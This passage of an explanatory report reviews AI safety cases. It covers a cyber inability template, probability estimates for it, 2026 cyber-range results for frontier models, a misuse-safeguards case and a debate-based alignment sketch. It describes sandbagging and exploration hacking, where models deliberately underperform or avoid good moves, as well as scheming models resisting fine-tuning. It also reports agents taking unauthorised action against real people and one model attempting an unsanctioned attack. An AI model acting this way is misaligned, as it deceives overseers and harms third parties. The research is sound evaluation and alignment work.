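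### From infrastructure to exercises

The template's proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises from cybersecurity training in which the player must find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a computer system. The player either finds the flag or does not, so a computer can mark the result. Designers can also adjust each exercise's difficulty and the skills it requires.

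The developer runs two sets of exercises, one on discovering weaknesses and one on exploiting them. The discovery exercises range from finding a known weakness given a short description, to finding one that existing software tools can detect, to finding a complex new one that those tools would miss. Goemans and colleagues suggest drawing some of them from Cybench, a published collection of capture-the-flag challenges for testing AI.

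The safety case then depends on whether a low score in the exercises means the model would be little help in a real attack. The developer has to justify both the exercises and the pass mark. The exercises are adequate if they resemble the steps of a real attack on infrastructure, or if scores on them predict success for some other reason. The evidence can come from experiments, experts, or studies of how well people can predict a model's results under untested conditions.

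The pass mark should correspond to human skill. Ideally, the developer would give the exercises to technical non-experts and apprentices, allow them only internet search, and record their scores. The developer would then know what kind of person normally achieves the same score as a model. Where such experiments are not available, experts can estimate how each kind of attacker would score.

Goemans and colleagues warn that people in a study may not have the motivation of real attackers or face the same practical constraints. If the apprentices give up early, their average score will be too low, and a fairly weak model could reach it, which will make the developer too cautious. But if non-experts give up early in a study of how much the model helps them, the developer will underestimate the danger.

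The first defeater at this step is that the people who choose the exercises may pick ones that the model does badly on, possibly because of commercial pressure to release it. Goemans and colleagues do propose a remedy here, which is for outsiders to validate the choice or for the developer to follow an external standard for test tasks. The second defeater is that total scores may hide real ability, because skills interact. A model could do badly overall in both sets and still be able to find and exploit one kind of weakness, which may be all an attacker needs.

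The second bare assumption is that only the exercises and the pass mark need checking. Unlike the split between conventional and novel attacks, this isn't meant to be true by logic. It leaves out, for example, how long the exercises remain a good stand-in for real infrastructure. Operators keep replacing their equipment, so exercises that passed a careful check on the day of the test could be outdated a year later.

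### Running the tests

The same exercises can produce different scores depending on how the testers run them. Goemans and colleagues describe three set-ups:

- In a fully automated test, the model works alone and a computer marks the result.
- In an automated test with human oversight, a tester can give the model hints or adjust the software around it. The tester varies the amount of help to find the minimum the model needs.
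- In a human uplift study, researchers run a randomised trial to measure how much better people do with the model's help.

A human uplift study most closely matches the danger in the example, which is a person using an AI model to do something beyond their own skills. But these studies are expensive and hard to design, and they might miss a danger that automated tests cover. An attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent that works through a task by itself, and this agent might be more capable than the same person using the model through a chat window. The developer should therefore use whichever combination of set-ups fits the risk model, and defend its choice with expert opinion and outside validation. The template lists no defeaters for this choice.

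Goemans and colleagues develop only the automated test with human oversight in detail. It measures how well the model does with a tester's help, not how well a non-expert would do with the model's help, which is what the claim about the water company concerns. A model that cannot solve an exercise might still explain an idea that lets a person solve it. A developer making this argument would probably need an uplift study as well, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from such studies.

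The final claim in the branch is about the result. In the version quoted by Barrett and colleagues, the claim is that the model "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". The evidence is the score itself, along with an independent review or second analysis to catch mistakes. This is the easiest claim in the template to verify, but it is slightly too weak. A model that exactly matches the apprentices would pass, even though the developer was supposed to show that the model would not lift a non-expert to their level. The developer could fix this by requiring a score below the baseline.

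### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A low score shows that a model is weak only if the testers brought out its full ability. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons this might not happen. In "prosaic underelicitation", the testers don't do enough to get good results from the model. In "sandbagging", the model deliberately does badly, for instance to avoid being shut down.

The effort testers need to make depends on the attacker in the risk model. A data analyst with $1,000 would get less out of a model than a government agency, so testers can make less effort when the attacker is the analyst. For the most capable attackers, testers should use the best methods available. They would refine their instructions to the model, give it tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work through a task in steps, and train it further on relevant examples. They would repeat this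 on a practice set until the model stopped failing for trivial reasons and further work brought little improvement.

This makes it harder to infer from a model's failure at easy attacks that it would fail at hard ones too. Suppose the testers put in only as much effort as a data analyst would, and the model fails the easy exercises. By the reasoning about easiest attacks, the developer need not worry much about hostile states either, but a state could get far better results from the same model. To rule out the risk from a state using only the easy exercises, the testers would have to work as hard on them as a state would, and the developer would lose part of the saving that made those exercises attractive.

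Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the effort was adequate. Independent reviewers should see a record of the testers' methods and transcripts of individual attempts. The developer can also show that it followed published guidelines, such as those of METR, which evaluates AI models, and that auditors have examined its internal procedures. It should also check public rankings of AI agents and developer forums for new techniques it may have missed.

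Two defeaters remain. Some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret, so the developer will never see every technique in use. A state may also have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software weaknesses. In both cases, Goemans and colleagues recommend a more conservative pass mark, so that a model could improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous. They don't say how large the margin should be, and the developer can't easily work that out because it would mean estimating the effect of methods and data the developer has never seen.

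The main evidence against sandbagging is supervised fine-tuning, in which the testers train the model on examples of the task done successfully. This training should bring out a hidden ability, so a model that still does badly probably lacks the ability. The defeater is that a scheming model might resist the training, though Goemans and colleagues thought this would require a sudden, large jump in capability. Developers could look for such jumps by comparing the performance of different-sized models in the same family. Fine-tuning could also fail to reveal an ability if the examples are poor, if the training doesn't carry over to new problems, or if the model can't learn the method in the examples but knows another that the testers hadn't thought of.

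In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that frontier models could deceive their testers in this way. They also thought sandbagging mattered less in a case about misuse by people than in one about the model's own intentions. They expected developers to combine inability arguments with evidence about alignment later. A few months afterwards, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues still counted elicitation and sandbagging among the technical questions that came up "time and time again" when they sketched safety cases.

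The third bare assumption is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. This may well be true, since the first covers the testers' failings and the second covers the model's behaviour. But Goemans and colleagues define lack of effort by what an attacker could foreseeably achieve, so a technique that nobody foresaw in 2024 but that became common in 2025 would fall outside both categories.

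### The limits its authors stated

All three bare assumptions are claims that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues described uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the central challenge for frontier AI safety cases, because the systems are opaque and can do so many different things. A developer can keep adding risk models and test set-ups, but the template has no criterion for when to stop.

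Goemans and colleagues also acknowledged that the template treats every claim as simply true or false, although a developer would be surer of some than of others. Small doubts add up in an argument with many steps. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60%. They suggested assigning a probability to each claim and combining them, which Barrett and colleagues attempted in February 2025.

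A more specific gap is that the template defines uplift only as an increase in an attacker's skill. Goemans and colleagues wrote in their introduction that criminals were already using AI to personalise and automate phishing. A criminal who sends a thousand convincing emails instead of ten may do far more damage without being more skilled. A model could therefore meet the template's central claim while greatly increasing the amount of crime. Goemans and colleagues called for a broader measure that would include the number and scale of attacks. They suggested that later work might also cover AI systems that attack without a human in charge. They considered this speculative in 2024, but later models have made it a practical concern.

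The template also leaves out safety culture and staff training, which the institute noted a full case would have to cover. The omission was deliberate, since the AI Security Institute had already said in August 2024 that it expected full cases to include evidence about how an AI company is organised. The template does allow for audits of a developer's incentives and division of responsibilities, but only as indirect evidence that the testers did their work properly. Both defeaters about commercial incentives concern how a company behaves under pressure, first when it chooses the exercises and again when it decides whether to withdraw a model. Outside validation can help with the exercises, but the developer would need other evidence for the withdrawal decision, showing who has the authority to make it and what they would lose by doing so. That evidence belongs to the part of the safety case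 that the template leaves out.

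## Later use of the cyber template and the loss of its main premise

In February 2025, three months after the template appeared, Barrett and five colleagues tried to work out how much confidence a reader should have in its conclusion. They belonged to the AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, and none of them had written the template. They followed a suggestion by Goemans and colleagues to give each claim a probability, so that a developer could see which doubts mattered most and when it had done enough work.

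### Putting numbers on the argument

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases of all kinds. The developer first checks that every step follows logically from the claims beneath it. Challengers then look for defeaters, and the developer has to refute each one or change the system or the argument. Finally, the developer decides whether it can accept any remaining doubts. It calculates a probability only for an argument that has passed the logical check, because a probability for an invalid argument would be meaningless.

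They worked on the half of the template about novel attacks. To make its monitoring, revision and shutdown procedures concrete, they supposed that the developer would detect any novel attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and take the model offline one day later, for a total of at most seven days. They added the historical claim that no novel attack had ever done more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection.

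All these figures were hypothetical, but the rewording improves on the template, which used similar evidence to claim that there was no risk of novel attacks. The new claim is also specific enough to dispute. For example, hackers without AI have gone undetected for weeks, and past damage may be a poor guide to attacks that only AI makes possible.

The seven-day claim has seven components: the three time limits, a side-claim for each, and one side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave these components probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gave them about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. When they instead added up the doubt in each component (100% minus its probability) and subtracted the total from 100%, they got a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To be 95% confident in this one fragment of the template,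 a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, and the full template has many more components.

A hypothetical example shows why there are two calculations. Suppose a safety case needs eight claims to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight are true is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If the claims may be related, the reviewer can't just multiply. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so their 5% chances of being false add up to 40%, and the reviewer can guarantee only a 60% chance that all eight are true. In the best case, the claims are all true or all false together, and that chance is 95%.

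The second calculation is exact only when no two doubts can be true at once. Barrett and colleagues wrongly describe it as exact when the doubts are independent, but this error does not affect its use as a lower limit. One team with one budget might run the monitoring, the revisions and the shutdown, so the three would tend to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the probabilities may therefore be too pessimistic.

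Obtaining the probabilities is harder. Forecasters sometimes use the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave each a role such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested this on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, and the resulting probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They then applied the method to the template's eight defeaters. The estimates put seven at between 62% and 73% likely to be true, and the eighth, that a scheming model might resist fine-tuning, at 19%.

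Repeated runs gave similar figures, but this is weak evidence that the figures are right, because fifty instances of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes. The seven estimates are also so close together that the method may not be able to distinguish serious defeaters from minor ones. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to resolve most of the defeaters with more work, so the estimates apply to the unfinished template, not a completed safety case.

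Both calculations also penalise thoroughness, because each added claim lowers the total unless it is certain. Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figure and recommend using it for comparisons. In the seven-day example, refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about executives refusing to shut the model down would raise it only to 20%. That comparison could help a developer decide what to investigate first, but it also depends on the initial probabilities.

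Barrett and colleagues concluded that numerical confidence was hard to justify, although trying to estimate it could improve a safety case. They also found that better estimates would not solve the problem of novel attacks, because a developer has to judge how much harm a remaining doubt might lead to before accepting it, and nobody can do that for an unforeseen kind of attack. They suggested putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

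People who had not written the template could extend it and find specific faults in it, which is some evidence that it is reusable. But they had no model to release and no test results, so they did not show that a developer could complete it. There is no sign that any developer has done so for a real model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not announced a completed version in its blog posts up to 26 October 2026, although a company could have written one privately. Google DeepMind has made an inability case for a real model, but it is about scheming rather than hacking.

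### The institute's 2026 tests

In its 2026 cyber tests, the institute graded capture-the-flag exercises as suitable for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners or experts. It defined the first three levels much as the template defines its attackers.

No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded on expert exercises 73% of the time. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it also completed more than 85% of the apprentice exercises. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the institute let models process up to 20 times as much text on the harder exercises. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4% on expert exercises and 99% on practitioner exercises, according to The Decoder.

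Each of these exercises tests a separate skill. To test whether a model can combine them, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

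The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, is closer to the template's example of an attack on a water company. It includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

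The institute also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections.

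The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

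The test conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run organisation. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. It was small, had none of the cloud services that most organisations use, and lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. However, the institute thought larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

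The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. They are still directly relevant to the template, because its central claim is about a model without safeguards.

### From hard attacks back to easy ones

The template tests only the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that fails at those would fail at harder ones. If so, a model that can carry out hard attacks can almost certainly help with easy ones. A developer who accepts this reasoning cannot claim that Mythos Preview or the Astra models are unable to help a beginner. A developer who rejects it would have to test far more combinations of attacker, method and target, because failure on the easiest attacks would no longer rule out the others. The scores on apprentice and practitioner exercises suggest that those tests would not support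 a claim of inability either.

According to Zorz, the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what the template's claim is about. Still, a model that can complete an attack alone from a simple objective leaves its user little to do, so skill is less of a barrier. Money would not be much of a barrier either, because the template's technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks, which is more than either Astra model typically needed to break into Zero Energy.

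The template's central claim is no longer credible for these models. The evidence doesn't prove that a data analyst using one of them could break into a real water company, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

The template's other main claim, that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, is also weaker. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had seen none of this in its earlier ranges. A developer could no longer treat novel attacks as speculative, as Goemans and colleagues did in 2024, although a new technique in a simulation is not the same as a new kind of attack in the real world.

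### Models that can still rely on inability

The template still suits models that do badly on the easy exercises, as the best models did in 2024. Today those would be older models, and perhaps small or specialised ones. A model can fail the hardest test and still be too capable for the template. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but OpenAI rates its cyber ability as "High", the level below "Critical". A Critical model can attack well-defended systems by itself, either by finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in many of them or by devising and carrying out new strategies. OpenAI could use Sol's failure to argue that the model is below Critical, but not to support the template's claim that the model would not help attackers at all. OpenAI can't make even the narrower claim about GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical at launch. The institute said its results supported that rating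 for both Astra models.

The position is hardest for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On separate exercises, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. A full-length run on that range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

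The institute did not know whether open-weight models would make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If they do, their developers will lose the inability argument and won't be able to rely on safeguards instead, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and developers can't monitor its use.

### Arguing from safeguards

The institute had helped write a successor argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, almost a year before the Mythos Preview tests. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the institute, and the first author was Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research. Its example is an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give attackers meaningful help. The paper states that a developer cannot make an inability case for such a model. Google DeepMind had taken the same position a month earlier in *An Approach to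 Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which calls for explicit protections once a model has dangerous abilities.

The developer first estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them from the protected assistant. The developer records how long each tester spends and how many requests succeed. It tests some safeguards, such as account bans, separately and adds the delay they would cause. The result is a curve that relates the time an attacker spends on the safeguards to the amount of help the attacker gets.

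To estimate risk from this curve, the developer also needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how long attackers will keep trying. As an invented example, suppose 100 beginners attempt a serious attack each year, of whom 90 give up after a month and ten continue for a year.

| Situation | Chance of success after a month | Chance of success after a year | Expected successful attacks per year |
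|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.3 |

In this example, the assistant adds 0.2 successful attacks a year with its safeguards and would add 1.8 without them. The developer multiplies the added attacks by the harm each would cause and compares the result with a limit it set in advance. It keeps testing after release because people may find faster ways past the safeguards. If the forecast for the coming month approaches the limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

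The successor therefore replaces the claim that the model is too weak with a claim that getting help from it takes too much effort. It also replaces the template's qualitative limit on risk with a number, such as expected deaths per year. This fits a suggestion from Bloomfield and Rushby, reported by Barrett and colleagues, that a developer who wants to argue for a probability should include it in the claim. But the developer still has to get some of the numbers from expert surveys. The argument has 11 claims at its lowest level. If all of them are necessary and independent, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that they are all true is about 57%.

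Several of the template's premises still apply in a different form. The harmful requests have to represent what real attackers would ask, just as the exercises had to resemble real attacks. The red team has to be more skilled than the attackers, with comparable resources and good reasons to try hard, which is the same elicitation problem as before. The model also has to behave in tests as it will in use. A refusal rate alone does not establish any of this. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a complete safety case would also need to estimate how much effort the successful attempts take and how much harm they could cause.

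The successor also keeps one claim about inability, that the assistant can cause the harm in question only by helping beginners in one particular way. A beginner here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute had expected something like this, writing that a developer relying on misuse safeguards would still need to show that the system could not cause harm intentionally.

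For the strongest models of 2026, that claim is also in doubt. A model that solves expert exercises might help professionals as well as beginners, and a developer would need a much more capable red team to test safeguards against professionals. Models can also do harm that no user asked for. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an unsanctioned attack. Safeguards that block harmful requests from users are not designed for a model that acts on its own. A developer would need either controls on the model's actions or a reason to believe it would not attempt harm.

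## The debate-based alignment sketch, claim by claim

The institute's debate sketch is an alignment argument about one hypothetical system. Buhl and colleagues assume there is a real possibility that models will develop harmful goals, but take no position on how likely this is. They ask what a developer would have to show.

The system is a language model that is slightly better than people at AI research. An AI company uses it internally, and the danger is that it sabotages the research by faking data, running misleading experiments or putting false claims in a paper. If the company relied on those results to build its next model, it could be badly wrong about whether that model was safe.

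The company runs two copies of the model. One, an "oracle", gives staff advice but cannot run code. The other, an agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question that would take people one or two weeks, and it works on it for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It sends back a kind of research paper, and staff reset the data centre. All the questions are about AI research, and none calls for a value judgement.

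The argument covers only the agent. The developer would need a separate argument for the oracle, which could manipulate the staff it advises, and another to show that the two copies do not secretly work together.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie. This standard is strict, but it means the developer doesn't have to work out what the agent intends.

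### Training by debate

Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its outputs and rewarding the outputs they prefer. This stops working when the raters can't tell good research from research that only looks good. Debate, introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives them help from a second, equally capable model. The two models argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. If a skilled opponent can expose most lies, the models should learn that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

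Research papers and large programs are too long for a judge to check in full, so the debaters narrow the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model has written a large change to a program and another model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The writer traces the function's steps to defend it, and the reviewer objects to a step that relies on a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company uses a different version. The judge now only has to check the version number. Checking that one fact can replace checking the whole program because the reviewer had every reason to pick the weakest point it could find.

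### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator method

Narrowing fails if the honest debater can't find the weak point. Suppose Alice, a dishonest debater, claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If he challenges a range that doesn't contain the factor, Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins.

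This is an obfuscated argument: both debaters know that it contains a flaw, but neither can find the flaw with the computing power available. Such arguments had already emerged in early debate experiments, and they were the main known obstacle to debate when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch. They based it on a new method, prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a month later. It works as follows:

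1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these show that Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, and loses if they show the opposite.
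4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
5. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true, and the last reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, Bob can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and so can't steer the debate to a range where Bob is badly wrong. Bob's estimate for the chosen range is probably off by only ten percentage points, and by about one after another split into ten, so Alice gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

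The method also has to stop Bob from cheating. If Bob gives misleading probabilities early, it will eventually have to contradict either itself or the judge. Because the available reward grows with each round, it will then lose more than it gained earlier.

### The four claims and their support

The argument that the agent is safe depends on four claims. The symbols ε′ and ε stand for error rates, with ε slightly higher to allow for some drift after training.

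| Claim | Support in the sketch | Main gap in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing strategy | A proof, still to come, that suitable models exist; signs that training has levelled off; a hunch about what might go wrong | Evidence that the debaters are not holding back |
| 2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof, still to come, about the debate method; theoretical arguments; trial debates | Evidence that small errors stay small, and that judges have no serious bias |
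| 3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below ε | Continued training | Evidence from a working system |
| 4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of possible attacks; a calculation | A way to rule out coordinated errors |

Buhl and colleagues left two of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank and concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hoped better techniques would make it much stronger. AISI also expected an alignment case to include tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, as well as a guarantee of this kind.

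### Claim 1: training has reached equilibrium

Training changes a model in small steps, so it can settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change would help either debater but a very different strategy might. Claim 1 requires a global equilibrium, where no other strategy would help either debater much.

The developer first has to show that models capable of such play could exist with realistic computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved this for Bob, showing that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold its own with a limited amount of extra computation. But their proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody has, so it doesn't give developers a way to train one. Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence that ordinary training would find the right models. Computers can solve games of this type efficiently when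 the game is small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is too large for that.

Next, the developer has to show that training has settled. The best evidence on this is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult maths problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. When they matched solvers and critics from different later stages against each other, the results were fairly stable, with no sign that the strategies were cycling.

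However, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, while the same model reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers. The model could therefore give better answers than it gave under debate, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why it didn't. The problem lies with claim 1 if the debaters missed better strategies, and with claim 2 if the judge rewarded wrong answers. The experiment also used a simple exchange of solution and critique, so it is weak evidence about whether the more complicated prover-estimator game would settle.

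Finally, the developer has to show that training didn't converge on the wrong behaviour. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a model with its own aims might deliberately avoid certain good moves, such as pointing out a flaw it wants to hide. Its reward would stop rising, and training would look complete. Their belief that this is the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and its evidence box is one of the two left blank.

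To rule out exploration hacking, the developer needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters have not passed up large rewards from strategies they never tried. Buhl and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring. Another idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, Bob had probably been arguing less well than it could. An advantage of this approach is that the developer only has to look for missed reward, not define or detect scheming. But these are ideas for research, and no one knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

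On the forum where Buhl and colleagues posted the sketch, one commenter objected that this requirement contains most of the alignment problem. If a model knew a password that people could check but never guess, a complete guarantee would have to ensure that training got the model to reveal it. A developer able to do that could get a model to reveal anything it knew that people could verify. The commenter thought partial solutions were feasible for models of limited ability. Such a solution could be enough for the sketch, which assumes a model only slightly better than people, but the developer would still have to show that it was good enough for its own model.

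Exploration hacking was hypothetical in May 2025. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on it in *Exploration Hacking*, training models to hold back on particular tasks. Some of these models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while performing normally on related ones. Several monitoring methods detected them, and training on examples of good performance quickly restored their abilities. The researchers also found that when leading models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned about holding back.

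This makes the danger more credible and shows that simple forms of it can be detected. It doesn't provide the guarantee, because Jang and colleagues knew which models were resisting and on which tasks. Their remedy, training the model on examples of good performance, would also be hard to use here. Developers would need such examples, and they would be using debate because people can't reliably recognise good research at this level.

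Kenton and colleagues ran a milder test by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. That is encouraging, but an instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has acquired on its own.

### Claim 2: equilibrium play is mostly correct

Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with the outcome of an imaginary exhaustive debate, in which the debaters follow up every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every branch. They don't compare the answers with the truth because a developer who knew the truth wouldn't need the agent. The exhaustive debate would be far too large to run. A real debate follows a single branch, as a game of Go follows one sequence of moves out of many, but its result is still evidence of which side had the stronger position.

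The developer therefore has to show that real debates give nearly the same answers as the exhaustive debate, and that those answers are true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues supplied a proof for the comparison with exhaustive debate. Its main conditions are that Alice can answer the subclaims correctly and that the answer to the main question is not too sensitive to errors in them. Let *s* measure this sensitivity and *d* be the number of times the debaters split a question. If each condition holds for all but a fraction δ/*s*^(*d*+1) of questions, then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5δ of them correctly at any close enough equilibrium. The sketch's error rate ε′ is therefore 5δ.

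The conditions are demanding. For example, with a target error rate of 0.001, a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds of splitting, δ is 0.0002 and *s*^(*d*+1) is 256, so each condition may fail on at most about one question in 1.3 million. Training also has to come so close to equilibrium that neither debater could gain more than about a millionth of the largest single reward by switching strategy. The proof's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 1.3 million squared, which is more than a trillion. Bob might need far less in practice, but the proof doesn't show that.

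A proof can also be wrong. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint contained an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. If a developer had used the earlier version to fill in the sketch, a central part of its safety case would have been a faulty proof.

### Stability

The sensitivity condition is called stability, and its evidence box is the other one left blank. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability *p* of being wrong, the main answer has at most a probability *s* × *p* of changing.

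Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with studies of a drug. If two-thirds of the studies find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the answer is certain to change, so *s* is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable, because one wrong step ruins it. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of error and the proof is certain to fail, so *s* is 100.

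AI research contains both kinds of reasoning. For example, a claim that a method usually helps may depend on many experiments, while a claim that a program is correct may depend on every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might use computer-checked proofs for the mathematics and debate for the rest, but nobody has shown how much of AI research would be stable enough for this to work.

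Without stability, the method becomes less useful but not more dangerous. Bob can reject an unstable argument, even a correct one, by expressing doubt about many of its steps. The company would lose good research, but Alice would not gain from false claims.

Buhl and colleagues hoped that a later method might do without stability. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since proved that this would require a different way of using the judge. They also designed a simpler method, in which Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can then either show that the split is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or pick a subclaim at random to pursue. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one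 in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false answer could reverse the majority, and Bob can object that the split is too sensitive.

With three rounds of splitting into 99 parts, checking every part would take almost a million judgements. If the sensitivity is 4 in each round, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least one in 64, so about 300 debates would be enough to catch it with 99% probability. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee applies to every question, whereas the prover-estimator proof gives only an average over many questions.

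Li and colleagues then proved that no method can do substantially better if it only asks human judges questions. A developer could still look for a more stable way to split a particular question. But if every way of splitting it is unstable, better debate rules of this kind won't help.

### Whether judges recognise the truth

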